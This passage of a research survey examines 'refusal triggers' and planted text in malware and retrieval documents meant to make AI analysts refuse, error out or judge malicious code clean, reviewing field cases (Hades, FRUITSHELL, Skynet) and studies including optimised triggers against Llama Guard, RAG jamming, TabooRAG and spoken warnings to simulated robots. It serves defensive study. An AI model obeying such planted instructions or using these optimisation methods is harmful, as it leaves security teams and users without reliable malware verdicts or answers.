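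ESET inferred the comment's purpose from its content and from the fact that it does nothing when the script runs. The group's behaviour in other recent attacks supports this reading. The group checked whether the victim's computer was running IDA, which disassembles software, or Wireshark, which records network traffic. A group that looks for human analysts' tools could plausibly have begun to consider AI analysts too.

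ESET classes GuardBreaker as a very simple prompt injection. The label fits if the model treats the comment as a request from its user and declines it, but not if a safety classifier blocks the file. ESET does not say which safeguard UAC-0099 had in mind, and the group may not have distinguished between them.

### Attempts to mislead AI analysis without a refusal

Most known text aimed at AI analysts has a different goal from Hades and GuardBreaker. Fetterman's survey covers 84 malware samples that Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. They belong to four families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Talos searched for malware with embedded language meant to influence automated analysis, so the sample count doesn't show how common such text is in malware generally. The definition also requires natural-language instructions, so a search based on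 it could miss a trigger made only of suggestive names or decoy code.

FRUITSHELL, the first of the four, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. It began with a two-line message to AI models that they did not need to analyse the script because it only generated prime numbers. The script contained no code for doing so. A model that believed the message might end its inspection early, as it would after a refusal, but with a verdict that the script was harmless.

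Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had taken only the comment. The copying shows how easily such text spreads but is weak evidence that the comment works. The actors may have copied it because doing so took no effort, and in Talos's tests even the best techniques of this general type steered the outcome in only about 35% of runs.

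Skynet, a Windows program uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal from the Netherlands in June 2025, was a cruder attempt. It contained a paragraph instructing a model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. In tests described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the paragraph and continued their analysis. The program seemed unfinished, since it set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point could only guess at the author's motive, suggesting practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

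Gaslight, a program that steals information from Apple computers, contains prompts intended to make AI-assisted analysis show errors. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported it in the same month as Hades. A false error, like a refusal, could leave a pipeline without a verdict, but the attacker imitates a technical fault and does not need to set off a safeguard. An analyst may also be less suspicious of an error message than of an unexplained refusal about weapons.

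ESET describes a malicious JavaScript package that repeats a stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the harmful code, apparently to fill a model's context window. ESET also suggests, without giving an example, that attackers could disguise parts of their code as confidential information. If a model then declined to discuss that code on privacy grounds, this would be another form of induced refusal.

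### Whether the triggers have worked

No public report names a security product that a refusal trigger has defeated. ESET identifies none in its account of GuardBreaker, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) states that public reporting names no model or product that the technique got past. Socket wrote that the Hades comment could cause refusals in weak pipelines, but did not report a case of this happening. It called the comment a practical trick against simple systems that rely on a language model first, and noted that conventional detection would still work.

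The nearest thing to a demonstration is an anecdote in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, which calls it unscientific. A user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the Hades file, and the service paused the chat. The user does not seem to have tried the file without the weapons text. That text may have had nothing to do with the pause, because the file was real malware and safeguards sometimes block malware analysis anyway. A chat service also differs from a security product, whose developer can choose what to send to the model and what to do if it refuses.

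Tom's Hardware warns that a developer who asks whether a package is safe might be told that it is. The anecdote does not support this, because a developer whose chat is paused gets no answer. The developer might still install the package after an unexplained pause, but that would be the developer's own mistake.

One reader of Schneier's article asked whether Socket's own AI scanner had withstood the trigger. Socket published its scanner's findings on one of the malicious packages, langchain-core-mcp, but that package contained only a loader that looked elsewhere on the computer for the JavaScript file with the comment. The package did not include that file, so the scanner's success doesn't show how it would have handled the trigger.

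Zscaler's report lists a false "clean" verdict as "observed" in the Hades file, but its evidence is StepSecurity's description of the file's text. Both companies observed an attempt to produce such a verdict, though neither reports a scanner that returned one.

The trigger did not keep the Hades packages hidden for long. Raj examined six of the packages, and Endor Labs had all of them quarantined within about half an hour of their publication. Raj points out as a warning sign that the attacker had uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool, which the projects' real maintainers did not use. This sign was visible without reading the file, so a model's refusal to read it would not have hidden the sign.

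Refusal triggers may work more often than these quick detections suggest, because researchers can describe only the malware that somebody has caught. If a trigger caused a scanner to skip a file and nothing else raised an alarm, there would be no report. Companies whose scanners had failed in this way would also have little reason to publicise it. But malware that steals credentials tends to attract attention eventually, and an investigator who traced a theft to a skipped file could find the refusal in the scanner's records, if the scanner kept them.

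## Tests of planted triggers on malware-analysis models

A fair test of a refusal trigger would submit the same malware to the same model many times, with and without the trigger. The trigger's effect is the difference between two rates:

effect = refusal rate (malware with trigger) − refusal rate (same malware without trigger)

Models refuse to analyze some malware even when nobody has planted a trigger, so measuring a trigger's effect requires comparing refusal rates with and without it. Public tests provide only part of this comparison. Some put triggers into harmless programs, and others used real malware but did not report results without the trigger. The largest test studied text meant to make the model judge a program harmless, not refuse to analyze it.

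### Text about weapons

In June 2026, JFrog tested several models on a malicious JavaScript package from the Shai-Hulud series. The file opened with text imitating classified documents about weapons, followed by the malicious code. JFrog submitted it through chat websites and APIs (the interfaces that programs use to reach a model), in the coding agent Claude Code and on a local machine. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis every time. Gemini's safeguards blocked it through the API, but its chat service identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

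In the blocked cases, JFrog could see the model note the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before a refusal replaced its unfinished analysis. This suggests that a separate safety classifier blocked the answer, rather than a refusal the model had been trained to give, since the model had been doing the work correctly up to that point.

The test was informal. JFrog gives no model versions or numbers of attempts and reports no run without the weapons text, so the classifier may have reacted instead to the malware or to the model's description of it. The Tom's Hardware anecdote about Fable has the same gap. Testers could get a good clue to which material caused the block by recording the category that Anthropic's API gives for a classifier's refusal.

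*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested similar text without the malware. The study ran from 22 March to 5 April 2026, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, and mainly tested whether misleading variable names survive when a model unscrambles code. Guzmán Lorenzo also planted material in a harmless JavaScript program that simulates a network of connected points, including false comments, legal threats and strings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In all seven tests, the model dismissed the text as dead code or prompt injection and carried on.

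These were single runs of different designs in Claude Code, and only some of them contained weapons strings. A trigger that works in a third of runs would fail seven times in a row about 6% of the time, because (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06. The result is therefore evidence against a trigger that nearly always works, but it doesn't rule out one that works occasionally.

JFrog's result is compatible with this one. JFrog's file contained real malware as well as the weapons text, the wording was different, and JFrog may have used other Claude models with other classifiers. Nobody has published a test of the JFrog file with its opening text deleted, which would separate these explanations.

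### Code that looks like malware

Code had a stronger effect than text in the Opus 4.6 study. Guzmán Lorenzo gave the harmless program functions that assembled stolen credentials, ransom notes and lists of exploits. When the code was readable, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs, by the study's measure.

A suspicious function name alone did not make Opus 4.6 refuse. The model analyzed what the code did, and it treated a function that calculated a distance as physics with "edgy names", even though the function's name suggested credential theft. This is weak evidence that triggers like the one in the fingerprinting script that veritas found would fail. The function name in that script referred to poisoning a water supply, which is a different forbidden subject, and a safety classifier might react to a name that the model itself disregards.

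The study's repeated runs went through the API, without tools, and produced these counts:

| Material and request | Model | Counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Readable malware-like functions | Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 |
| Readable malware-like functions | Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 |
| Scrambled file with misleading names and no malware | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 |
| Same file, request framed as a practical task | Opus 4.6 | 1 of 5 |
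| Same file, request framed as a security task | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 |
| Scrambled file with misleading names and malware-like functions | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 |

Three refusals in three runs are compatible with a refusal rate well below 100%. A model that refused 40% of the time would refuse every time in about 6% of three-run tests.

Scrambling the malware-like functions reversed the outcome in one run. Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, treated the scrambled file as a forensic problem and recovered all of the code. Attackers routinely scramble their code, so this would help defenders if it were reliable, but other runs went differently. A scrambled file that combined the same functions with misleading names avoided a refusal in a single Claude Code run, but all five API runs counted as refusals. When Guzmán Lorenzo gave Claude Code a partly scrambled file with more realistic malware, the model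 called the whole file malware and declined to read further.

The difference between the two interfaces has several possible causes. In Claude Code the model could run commands and examine a file in stages, whereas through the API it had to answer in a single response. Guzmán Lorenzo also judged the Claude Code runs by hand and the API runs automatically.

### Warnings counted as refusals

That automatic method was a keyword search that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain words or phrases, including "I won't", "malware", "compromised" and "do not run". A good malware report could easily contain the last three, so an answer that explained each malicious function and warned the user could get the same score as one that gave no help.

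The five refusals under security framing are the most doubtful, because that file contained no malware. An answer to a security question will probably mention malware, even if only to say that there is none, so the search may have picked up the subject of the question.

Guzmán Lorenzo checked the search's results for ten answers, including some from the security-framed runs, and agreed with all ten. This is some evidence that the refusals were real. But a search that was wrong a quarter of the time would pass such a check about 6% of the time, and Guzmán Lorenzo had also designed the experiment.

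Even a genuine refusal in this study might not have harmed a defender. The user usually wanted the model to unscramble or rebuild the code. A model that calls a file malware and stops has failed at that task, but it has still produced the verdict required for malware scanning. To measure denial of service, a tester would have to record separately whether the model gave a verdict, whether the verdict was right and whether the model explained the code. The phrase search in the student competition study had a similar fault.

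### Acoda

Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Acoda*, a study aimed at protecting proprietary code from AI analysis. They altered 100 working Python solutions to programming exercises, not malware, and then asked models to restore the code. Most of the solutions were 50 to 100 lines long.

They designed eight transformations that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Four are meant to trigger refusals: alarming comments, variable names and function names that suggest prohibited activities, and insecure code that never runs. Three are meant to confuse the model with false summaries, encoded strings and misleading error-handling blocks. The eighth inserts the markers that models use to end their output, to try to cut the answer short.

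A genetic search, which imitates natural selection, chose the combinations. It applied each transformation alone and asked three small coding models to restore the result. It then scored their answers, kept the best versions and added transformations from other successful versions. After two rounds each program carried three transformations. The score for one model's answer was

A = [0.7 (S + B) + 0.3 (C + M)] / 2

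where S is the rate of syntax errors in the returned code, B is the share of tests it fails, C measures any increase in its branching and M compares it with the original program. A refusal received 1 on all four, which gives the maximum score of A = 1. An explanation in prose received 0. The search therefore favoured transformations that led to refusals.

For the final results, Rao and colleagues added the refusal rate to the rate of failed tests and called the sum the attack success rate. On the three models that guided the search, the two parts were very different:

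| Model | Refusals, random choice | Refusals, after search | Failed tests, after search | Success, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 26% | 70% | 25% | 95% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21% | 84% | 14% | 98% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

CodeGemma never refused, so the attack's 50% success rate against it came entirely from faulty code. The search did worse than random choice, which had reached 62%, because it selected for refusals. Rao and colleagues suggest that CodeGemma had weak safety training.

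They then tried the finished programs on seven other models and reached success rates of up to about 70%. GPT-4o refused in more than 40% of cases. This is the closest the study comes to a result for a widely used hosted model. For larger models such as Llama 3.3, total success was typically 40% to 60%, and refusals made up the smaller part of it. Llama 3.3 returned code for 83 of the programs, so it refused at most 17. DeepSeek-R1 returned code for 93, so it refused at most 7.

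Some of the counted refusals may have had nothing to do with safety. GPT-3.5, an older model, sorted the prose answers and counted a statement that the code was too difficult as a refusal. The alarming comments also included instructions to stop and return a fixed reply. A model that followed them had obeyed a prompt injection, and its safety training may have played no part. The failed tests are also hard to interpret, because small models make mistakes when they rewrite ordinary code too, and Rao and colleagues report no failure rate for the unaltered programs.

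The study does not isolate the effect of the four refusal-inducing transformations as a group. In the closest test, an ablation, Rao and colleagues applied one transformation at a time to 100 programs and gave them to DeepSeek-Coder. All eight transformations had some effect, but the test measured failure to restore the code, which again combines refusals with errors.

Every finished program from the search contained the alarming comments, while the false summaries appeared least often. The search's score rewarded refusals most, so the comments probably contributed to many of them, at least in the small models. In an earlier trial on ten programs, insecure dead code with a warning comment drew refusals from DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama in fewer than half of 30 attempts each. DeepSeek-R1, a larger and later model, recognised one such piece of dead code and deleted it.

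### Text meant to change the verdict

Tests of verdict-steering injection use real malware and give some idea of how often planted text of any kind affects an analysis. Cloudflare (2026) ran the largest. It took 100 scripts that customers had used for phishing, traffic tunnelling and other abuse, and scattered through them between 1 and 1,000 comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. Seven unnamed models then judged the scripts. Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls but does not explain why this exceeds the 16,100 needed for seven models to judge 23 versions of each script.

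The attack succeeded when a model did not flag a malicious script. With 20 comments, the detection rate of one cheaper model fell from 90% to 67%. Another cheap model's rate rose from 65% to 75%, and reached 91% with 1,000 comments. Flagship models from the same developer changed little with 20 comments, but with 1,000 comments they were more likely to flag the scripts.

Cloudflare concludes that the comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file, because detection in that group averaged 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts. The size of the files may explain this result better:

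| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Comments are more likely to fall below 1% of a large file than of a small one, so the group probably contained few of the small scripts that models detect most easily. Leaving out the 36 smallest scripts lowers average detection without a single comment:

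(18 × 100 + 3 × 70.8 + 10 × 70.0 + 33 × 17.6) / 64 ≈ 51.5%

This is already slightly below the 53.3% that Cloudflare attributes to sparse comments. Weighted across all 100 scripts, detection was 66.8% without comments and 66.9% with 20 comments, so the comments made almost no difference on average, although they clearly affected at least one model.

Refusals are a minor part of this study. With 1,000 comments, two of the flagship models sometimes refused or returned garbled text. Cloudflare doesn't report how often this happened, and it left malformed replies out of its comparison by comment share. That is reasonable in a study of false verdicts, but an attacker who wants to prevent a verdict would count those replies as successes.

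Cisco Talos measured the effect of text that instructs AI analysts. According to Fetterman, the most effective techniques produced a result that favoured the attacker in about 35% of runs. This description could cover a false verdict, a milder one or an unfinished analysis. The 35% figure may not apply to weapons text, which could set off a classifier without instructing the model to do anything.

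A believable story can be far more effective than an instruction. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added data to Windows malware to present it as part of a genuine security product. Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of the original files as malicious, but it classified 30 of them as benign after the change. When the researchers planted explicit instructions instead, Gemini classified none of the 35 as benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 classified none as benign even with the story.

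Choi and colleagues also report a looser measure of success, which counts any verdict other than "malicious", including "unknown", which means the model declined to classify the file. By this measure, the story succeeded on 25 of the 35 files with GPT-5.5 Pro and 15 with Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 Pro had already rated nine of its 25 files as only suspicious before the change, so the story was not responsible for all 25 verdicts.

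The number of "unknown" verdicts can be calculated from the average downgrade. On the researchers' scale, "suspicious" is one step below "malicious" and "unknown" is two. GPT-5.5 Pro's verdicts averaged 0.80 steps below "malicious", or 28 steps in total over the 35 files. If its 25 non-malicious verdicts add up to 28 steps and none was "benign", three must have been "unknown". The same calculation gives none for Opus 4.7. The story made these models less certain but seldom left the defender without a verdict.

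### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the tests is probably which safeguard reacted. In JFrog's test, Gemini handled the file in its chat service but blocked the same file through the API, and Claude's partial answers showed an analysis in progress. Most of the models in the Acoda study have downloadable weights and can run without a provider's classifiers, so their refusals more likely came from training or from obeying the comments. Refusal rates from one kind of system are therefore a poor guide to rates in the other.

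Newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored the instruction that Check Point Research found in the Skynet sample in 2025, while the small models in the Acoda study date from 2023 and 2024. But a provider can add a stricter classifier to a more capable model, and the resulting system may refuse more often than its predecessor. Choi and colleagues tested the newest models named in the formal studies, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, only with a false story, not with a refusal trigger. JFrog's informal test is therefore the most recent public evidence on refusal triggers in hosted models.

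The defender's description of the task also affects whether the model refuses. Opus 4.6 received the same malware-free file under three task descriptions and refused zero, one and five times out of five, though the doubts about the keyword search apply here too. Willison (2026) relays a similar case from the security expert Katie Moussouris, in which Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but worked on it when researchers asked for repairs. These results agree with Campbell and colleagues' finding that defensive requests with security-sensitive wording draw more refusals. A trigger that works on one company's scanner may therefore fail on another company's scanner that uses the same model.

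The effect of a trigger's position is less clear. JFrog argues that a classifier weighs the whole input, so a trigger at the end of a file would work as well as one at the beginning. But if an agent reads a file in pieces, a trigger in the first piece could stop it before it reaches the malicious code. JFrog reports no separate results for different positions. Cloudflare scattered its comments at random, while the Hades comment and the text in JFrog's sample came first.

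A large file can make a model miss malicious code even without a trigger. The models in the Cloudflare test accepted between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so Cloudflare had to shorten any script over 3 MB, which may have removed the malicious part. Models also missed malicious code that fit within their limits when it was surrounded by a large amount of harmless library code. The Hades JavaScript file was about 5.4 million bytes, which would put it in the size group where detection was 17.6% even without comments. If a scanner missed that file, its length could have been the cause, and a tester would have to rule this out before attributing the miss to the weapons text.

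| Test | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Real malware that opened with weapons text | A safeguard blocked the analysis | Claude in every mode and Gemini through its API; not ChatGPT, DeepSeek or local Qwen |
| Guzmán Lorenzo | Harmless program with inert text, including weapons strings | Refusal, judged by hand | 0 of 7 runs on Opus 4.6 |
| Guzmán Lorenzo | Harmless program with readable malware-like functions | Refusal, by keyword search | 3 of 3 on Opus 4.6 and 3 of 3 on Haiku 4.5 |
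| Guzmán Lorenzo | Malware-like functions, scrambled | Refusal, judged by hand | 0 of 1 on Opus 4.6 |
| Rao and colleagues | Harmless Python programs with three transformations each | Refusal or stated difficulty, plus failed tests | Up to about 70% on seven models; GPT-4o refused over 40% |
| Cloudflare | Malicious scripts with reassuring comments | Script not flagged as malicious | With 20 comments, one model's detection fell from 90% to 67%; the average barely changed |
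| Fetterman | Text instructing AI analysts | Outcome in the attacker's favour | About 35% of runs for the best techniques |
| Choi and colleagues | Windows malware posing as a security product | Verdict changed from malicious to benign | 30 of 35 on Gemini 2.5 Pro; none on GPT-5.5 Pro or Opus 4.7 |

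## Optimised triggers against classifiers, retrieval systems and robots

The comments about weapons in the Hades and GuardBreaker scripts look handwritten, but an attacker can also have a program search for a trigger. The program tries many pieces of text and keeps those that come closest to causing a refusal. In the Acoda study, such a search chose among eight ready-made changes to code. Other researchers have searched for the wording itself to attack safety classifiers and question-answering systems, and in a related study, ordinary phrases stopped simulated robots. None of these experiments gave a model malware to analyse, but they compared behaviour with and without the planted text, which most tests on malware do not do.

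### Computing a trigger for a safety classifier

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) describes an attacker who wants an AI service to block every request from a chosen user. The attacker cannot tamper with the server. Instead, the attacker adds a few words to a template stored on the user's machine, which the user's software wraps around each question. The attacker might do this by exploiting a flaw in the software or persuading the user to download a doctored template. The paper also mentions a route closer to malware analysis, in which an agent copies a file's contents into a model's input, so whoever wrote the file can add the words.

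In the strongest version of the attack, the classifier is an open-weight model, so the attacker also has its parameters. The search looks for the text *a* that minimises

L(a) = (1/|M|) Σ CE(f(m ⊕ a), "unsafe") + w₁ · length(a)² + w₂ · sim(a, a₀)

The sum runs over M, a sample of harmless requests that the classifier f normally accepts, and m ⊕ a is one of those requests with the text a added. CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier outputs "unsafe", so it falls as that probability rises. The attacker averages over many requests because they do not know what the user will ask. The second term penalises the text's length in characters, and the third penalises its similarity in meaning to a₀, the openly harmful request from which the search starts. Zhang and colleagues set w₁ to 0.0001 and w₂ to 0.1.

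In each round, the program uses the classifier's gradients to find tokens whose replacement would make "unsafe" more likely. It also tries deleting tokens, then keeps the version with the lowest loss. Against Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier, a standard search produced triggers averaging 179 characters, while the full method averaged 40. That reduction lowers the length penalty from 3.2 to 0.16, which would outweigh a fall in the probability of "unsafe" from nearly 100% to 5%. To avoid choosing short text that does not work, the program discards any version that blocks fewer than 60% of the sample requests before comparing losses.

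Zhang and colleagues tested the results on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They attacked three generations of Llama Guard and Vicuna, a chat model with its own safety training:

| Safeguard | Blocked, text at the end | Blocked, text at a random point | Blocked, random point and no listed toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
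| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 99.9% | 94.3% | 88.5% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked 97.4% of requests when triggers of about 30 characters, limited to English words, were added to the end. The paper calls such text seemingly safe, but the weight on the third term is small, and many of the triggers were strings of unrelated words that still included something alarming. The last column is better evidence that a trigger need not contain an obviously dangerous word. It also shows that Llama Guard became easier to attack this way from one generation to the next.

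An attacker who could only send requests and read the answers did worse. This version of the search blocked 85.1% of requests to Llama Guard 3 with text added at the end, 52.7% to GPT-3.5 and 15.5% to GPT-4o. Triggers computed on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests to its predecessor but only 0.7% to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects models such as GPT-4o. That explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o, unlike later reasoning models, does not work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

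They also tried corrupting the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. After training on harmless requests paired with refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of test requests. When the examples taught it to refuse only after a particular harmless sentence, it refused 77.8% of requests containing that sentence. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were 2.3% and 12.5%. A malware author would rarely have this kind of access.

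Zhang and colleagues tried two defences. One randomly altered the input, since computed text often stops working when a few characters change. The other added its own computed text to counteract the attacker's. The defences could cut the attack's success rate to about 40%, but they left the classifier catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones. The researchers recommend ordinary protection against software flaws and phishing, and a manual check of the whole system when many requests start to fail.

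These scores describe models from 2023 and 2024. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns to associate refusal with every cue in those requests, including harmless ones. This could explain why short fragments can have such an effect. An attacker could find such cues through a search without knowing what they are. The explanation concerns trained refusal, but a classifier also learns from labelled examples and could pick up accidental cues in the same way.

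Newer classifiers that inspect images have a similar weakness. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made changes to harmless pictures that people could not see but that led four image-and-text classifiers to call them unsafe. They looked for a change δ to an image I such that

G(I + δ, T) = unsafe for every likely question T, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where G is the classifier and ε limits how much any pixel value may change. Matching the image's internal representation to that of a single unsafe picture worked poorly when the user's question changed. The researchers matched it to a varied collection of unsafe pictures instead, and reached success rates of 78% to 84% with questions they had not seen in advance. They could also steer the classifier towards a particular accusation, such as violence. The attack requires the classifier's parameters, so it threatens open-weight classifiers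 more than a provider's private ones.

### Documents that block a question

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for the documents most similar to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. A security team might use RAG to answer questions about its incident reports, logs and threat intelligence. If outsiders can add documents to the collection, an attacker can plant one that stops the model from answering.

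Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming. Their planted document has two parts. The first repeats the expected question, so that the system retrieves the document. The second is 50 tokens of nonsense. A program changes these one token at a time, submits the question to the system, and keeps whichever version brings the answer closest to a chosen refusal. They tried three refusals, which cited a lack of information, a risk of harm and a risk of misleading the user. The planted document only had to compete with the four others that the system usually retrieved alongside it.

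The attacker does not need to know which model the system uses, but must query the system many times and edit the document between attempts. Models that scored higher on existing safety tests tended to be more vulnerable. Shafran and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the attack relies partly on a model's tendency to refuse.

### TabooRAG

TabooRAG, a more recent method, needs neither nonsense text nor contact with the target (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*). A language model writes an ordinary-looking document that presents the answer to a question as restricted. In the paper's example, the question asks the target to identify something harmless, and the document is a false protective order that makes the disclosure look illegal. The document does not tell the target to refuse. The method uses three kinds of pretext: physical harm, social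 bias and breaches of legal or other rules.

The attack on a question q succeeds if

d ∈ R(q, K ∪ {d}) and G(q, R(q, K ∪ {d})) is a refusal

where K is the original collection, d is the planted document, R returns the retrieved documents and G is the answering model. Both conditions matter, because a document that no search returns has no effect and one that the model ignores is harmless.

The attacker tests each document on a private imitation of the target. GPT-5.2 writes the document, and a substitute model, usually DeepSeek-V3.2, tries to answer the question with it. If the document ranks too low or the substitute answers, GPT-5.2 receives a record of the failure and tries again. The program also keeps a library of approaches that have worked on similar questions. Without this library, the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2 in one dataset fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. Each document took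 about 9 model calls, compared with 3,913 for jamming.

Li and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three public datasets. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered before the attack. On average, TabooRAG blocked 66.2% of these. The rate on GPT-5.2 was 76.3% for Natural Questions, 68.5% for MS MARCO and 94.5% for HotpotQA. The published percentages imply that the HotpotQA rate is based on only about 65 of the 200 questions, those GPT-5.2 could answer before the attack. The researchers classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any sensitive subject.

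Some of the blocked answers were "I don't know", which the system's instructions told the model to say when the documents contained no answer. To test whether these were refusals, Li and colleagues removed that instruction in 212 cases, and 206 of the answers became explicit refusals. This supports their interpretation but does not settle it, because a model that lacked information and was no longer told to say "I don't know" might also have declined in other words.

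The documents transferred well between models. The table gives the share of Natural Questions that documents developed against one model blocked on another:

| Developed against | Blocked on Llama-3-8B | Blocked on Qwen3-32B | Blocked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Blocked on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.1% | 49.3% | 47.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 73.3% | 68.3% | 79.6% |
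| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.6% | 65.1% | 64.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 53.4% | 61.8% | 90.7% |

When documents developed against one model were used on a different one, they blocked between 42.3% and 85.2% of questions. Documents developed against the small Llama-3-8B blocked GPT-5.2 more often than they blocked Llama itself. The nonsense strings that Zhang and colleagues computed on Llama Guard 3 had almost no effect on GPT-4o, probably because they exploited quirks of one classifier, whereas different models interpret a believable legal restriction in much the same way. In the document tests, GPT-5.2 was a target but also wrote the documents and judged the refusals. Documents written by five weaker models still blocked between 41.7% and 65.7% of questions on GPT-5.2.

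Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar things for similar reasons. The same documents tended to succeed or fail on many models at once. The reactions of models from other families to a document predicted a given model's reaction with an AUC of 0.80, while the words in the question and document predicted it no better than guessing. Shared safety training would explain this pattern, but so would differences in how convincing the documents were or how clearly the competing documents answered the question.

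The study also tested an older method, MutedRAG, that closely resembles the weapons comments in malware. Its planted document contains the user's question followed by a harmful request on an unrelated subject. On Natural Questions, the method blocked answers to 74.8% of questions on Llama-3-8B, 11.4% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.6% on GPT-5.2. Newer models apparently distinguish such a request from the user's own. This is consistent with the small test in which Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed weapons text in a harmless program. Together, the results suggest that such crude triggers now have little effect on trained refusal, and that a separate safety classifier is a more likely target.

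TabooRAG also helps answer whether planted text alone can put a model into a refusing state, which the 2024 work on the refusal direction left open. Li and colleagues measured the activations of five open-weight models along such a direction. The MutedRAG text pushed Llama-3-8B towards refusal but left more capable models closer to their state for harmless requests. The TabooRAG documents pushed all five towards refusal, and a substantial share crossed the boundary between the typical states for harmless and harmful requests.

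Six defences gave uneven protection:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Prompt-injection detector | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Relevance filter | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Second check of each refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Plausibility check on new documents | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
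| Fake-news classifier on new documents | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The figures are the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2. The injection detector could do little because the planted documents contain no instructions, and it sometimes made matters worse by removing genuine documents and keeping the planted one. The second check failed because the planted document gave the model a plausible reason for refusing, and a checker that reads the same false evidence is likely to reach the same conclusion.

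### Warnings spoken to robots

A model may also abandon a task because it believes a warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) simulated a household robot that receives a camera image, an instruction and a transcript of nearby speech, then chooses an action. An attacker with a loudspeaker might add a phrase of one to five tokens to the transcript. The researchers wrote 15 such phrases in English and Chinese without optimisation, some commanding the robot to stop and others reporting hazards. The study used neither a physical robot nor real sound, so it tested only the model's decision.

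The four models were Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B, all of which process images as well as text. Steinberg and Gal tested each model with seven alternative system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), which they call defences, although the first is an undefended baseline. They counted hard stops and measured a broader "disruption success rate", which also includes unnecessary alerts to people and replies in which the robot acknowledges the warning without continuing its task.

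These are the results for the five most effective phrases. The averages give each model equal weight:

| Instruction about speech | Hard stops, average | Any disruption, average | Hard stops, Qwen | Any disruption, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; speech trusted | 67.6% | 72.1% | 84% | 96% |
| Obey only the registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% | 94% | 100% |
| Check warnings against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% | 28% | 86% |
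| Slow down and alert the operator, but do not stop | 24.2% | 53.0% | 45% | 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% | 28% | 100% |
| Treat all speech as unreliable | 11.7% | 40.9% | 10% | 98% |
| Require three signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% | 6% | 87% |

Qwen showed the clearest change in behaviour. When it was prompted to treat all speech as unreliable, hard stops fell from 84% to 10% of trials, but it was still disrupted in another 88%, mostly because it used its turn to say that it had noted the warning and would ignore it. Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but do not prevent it.

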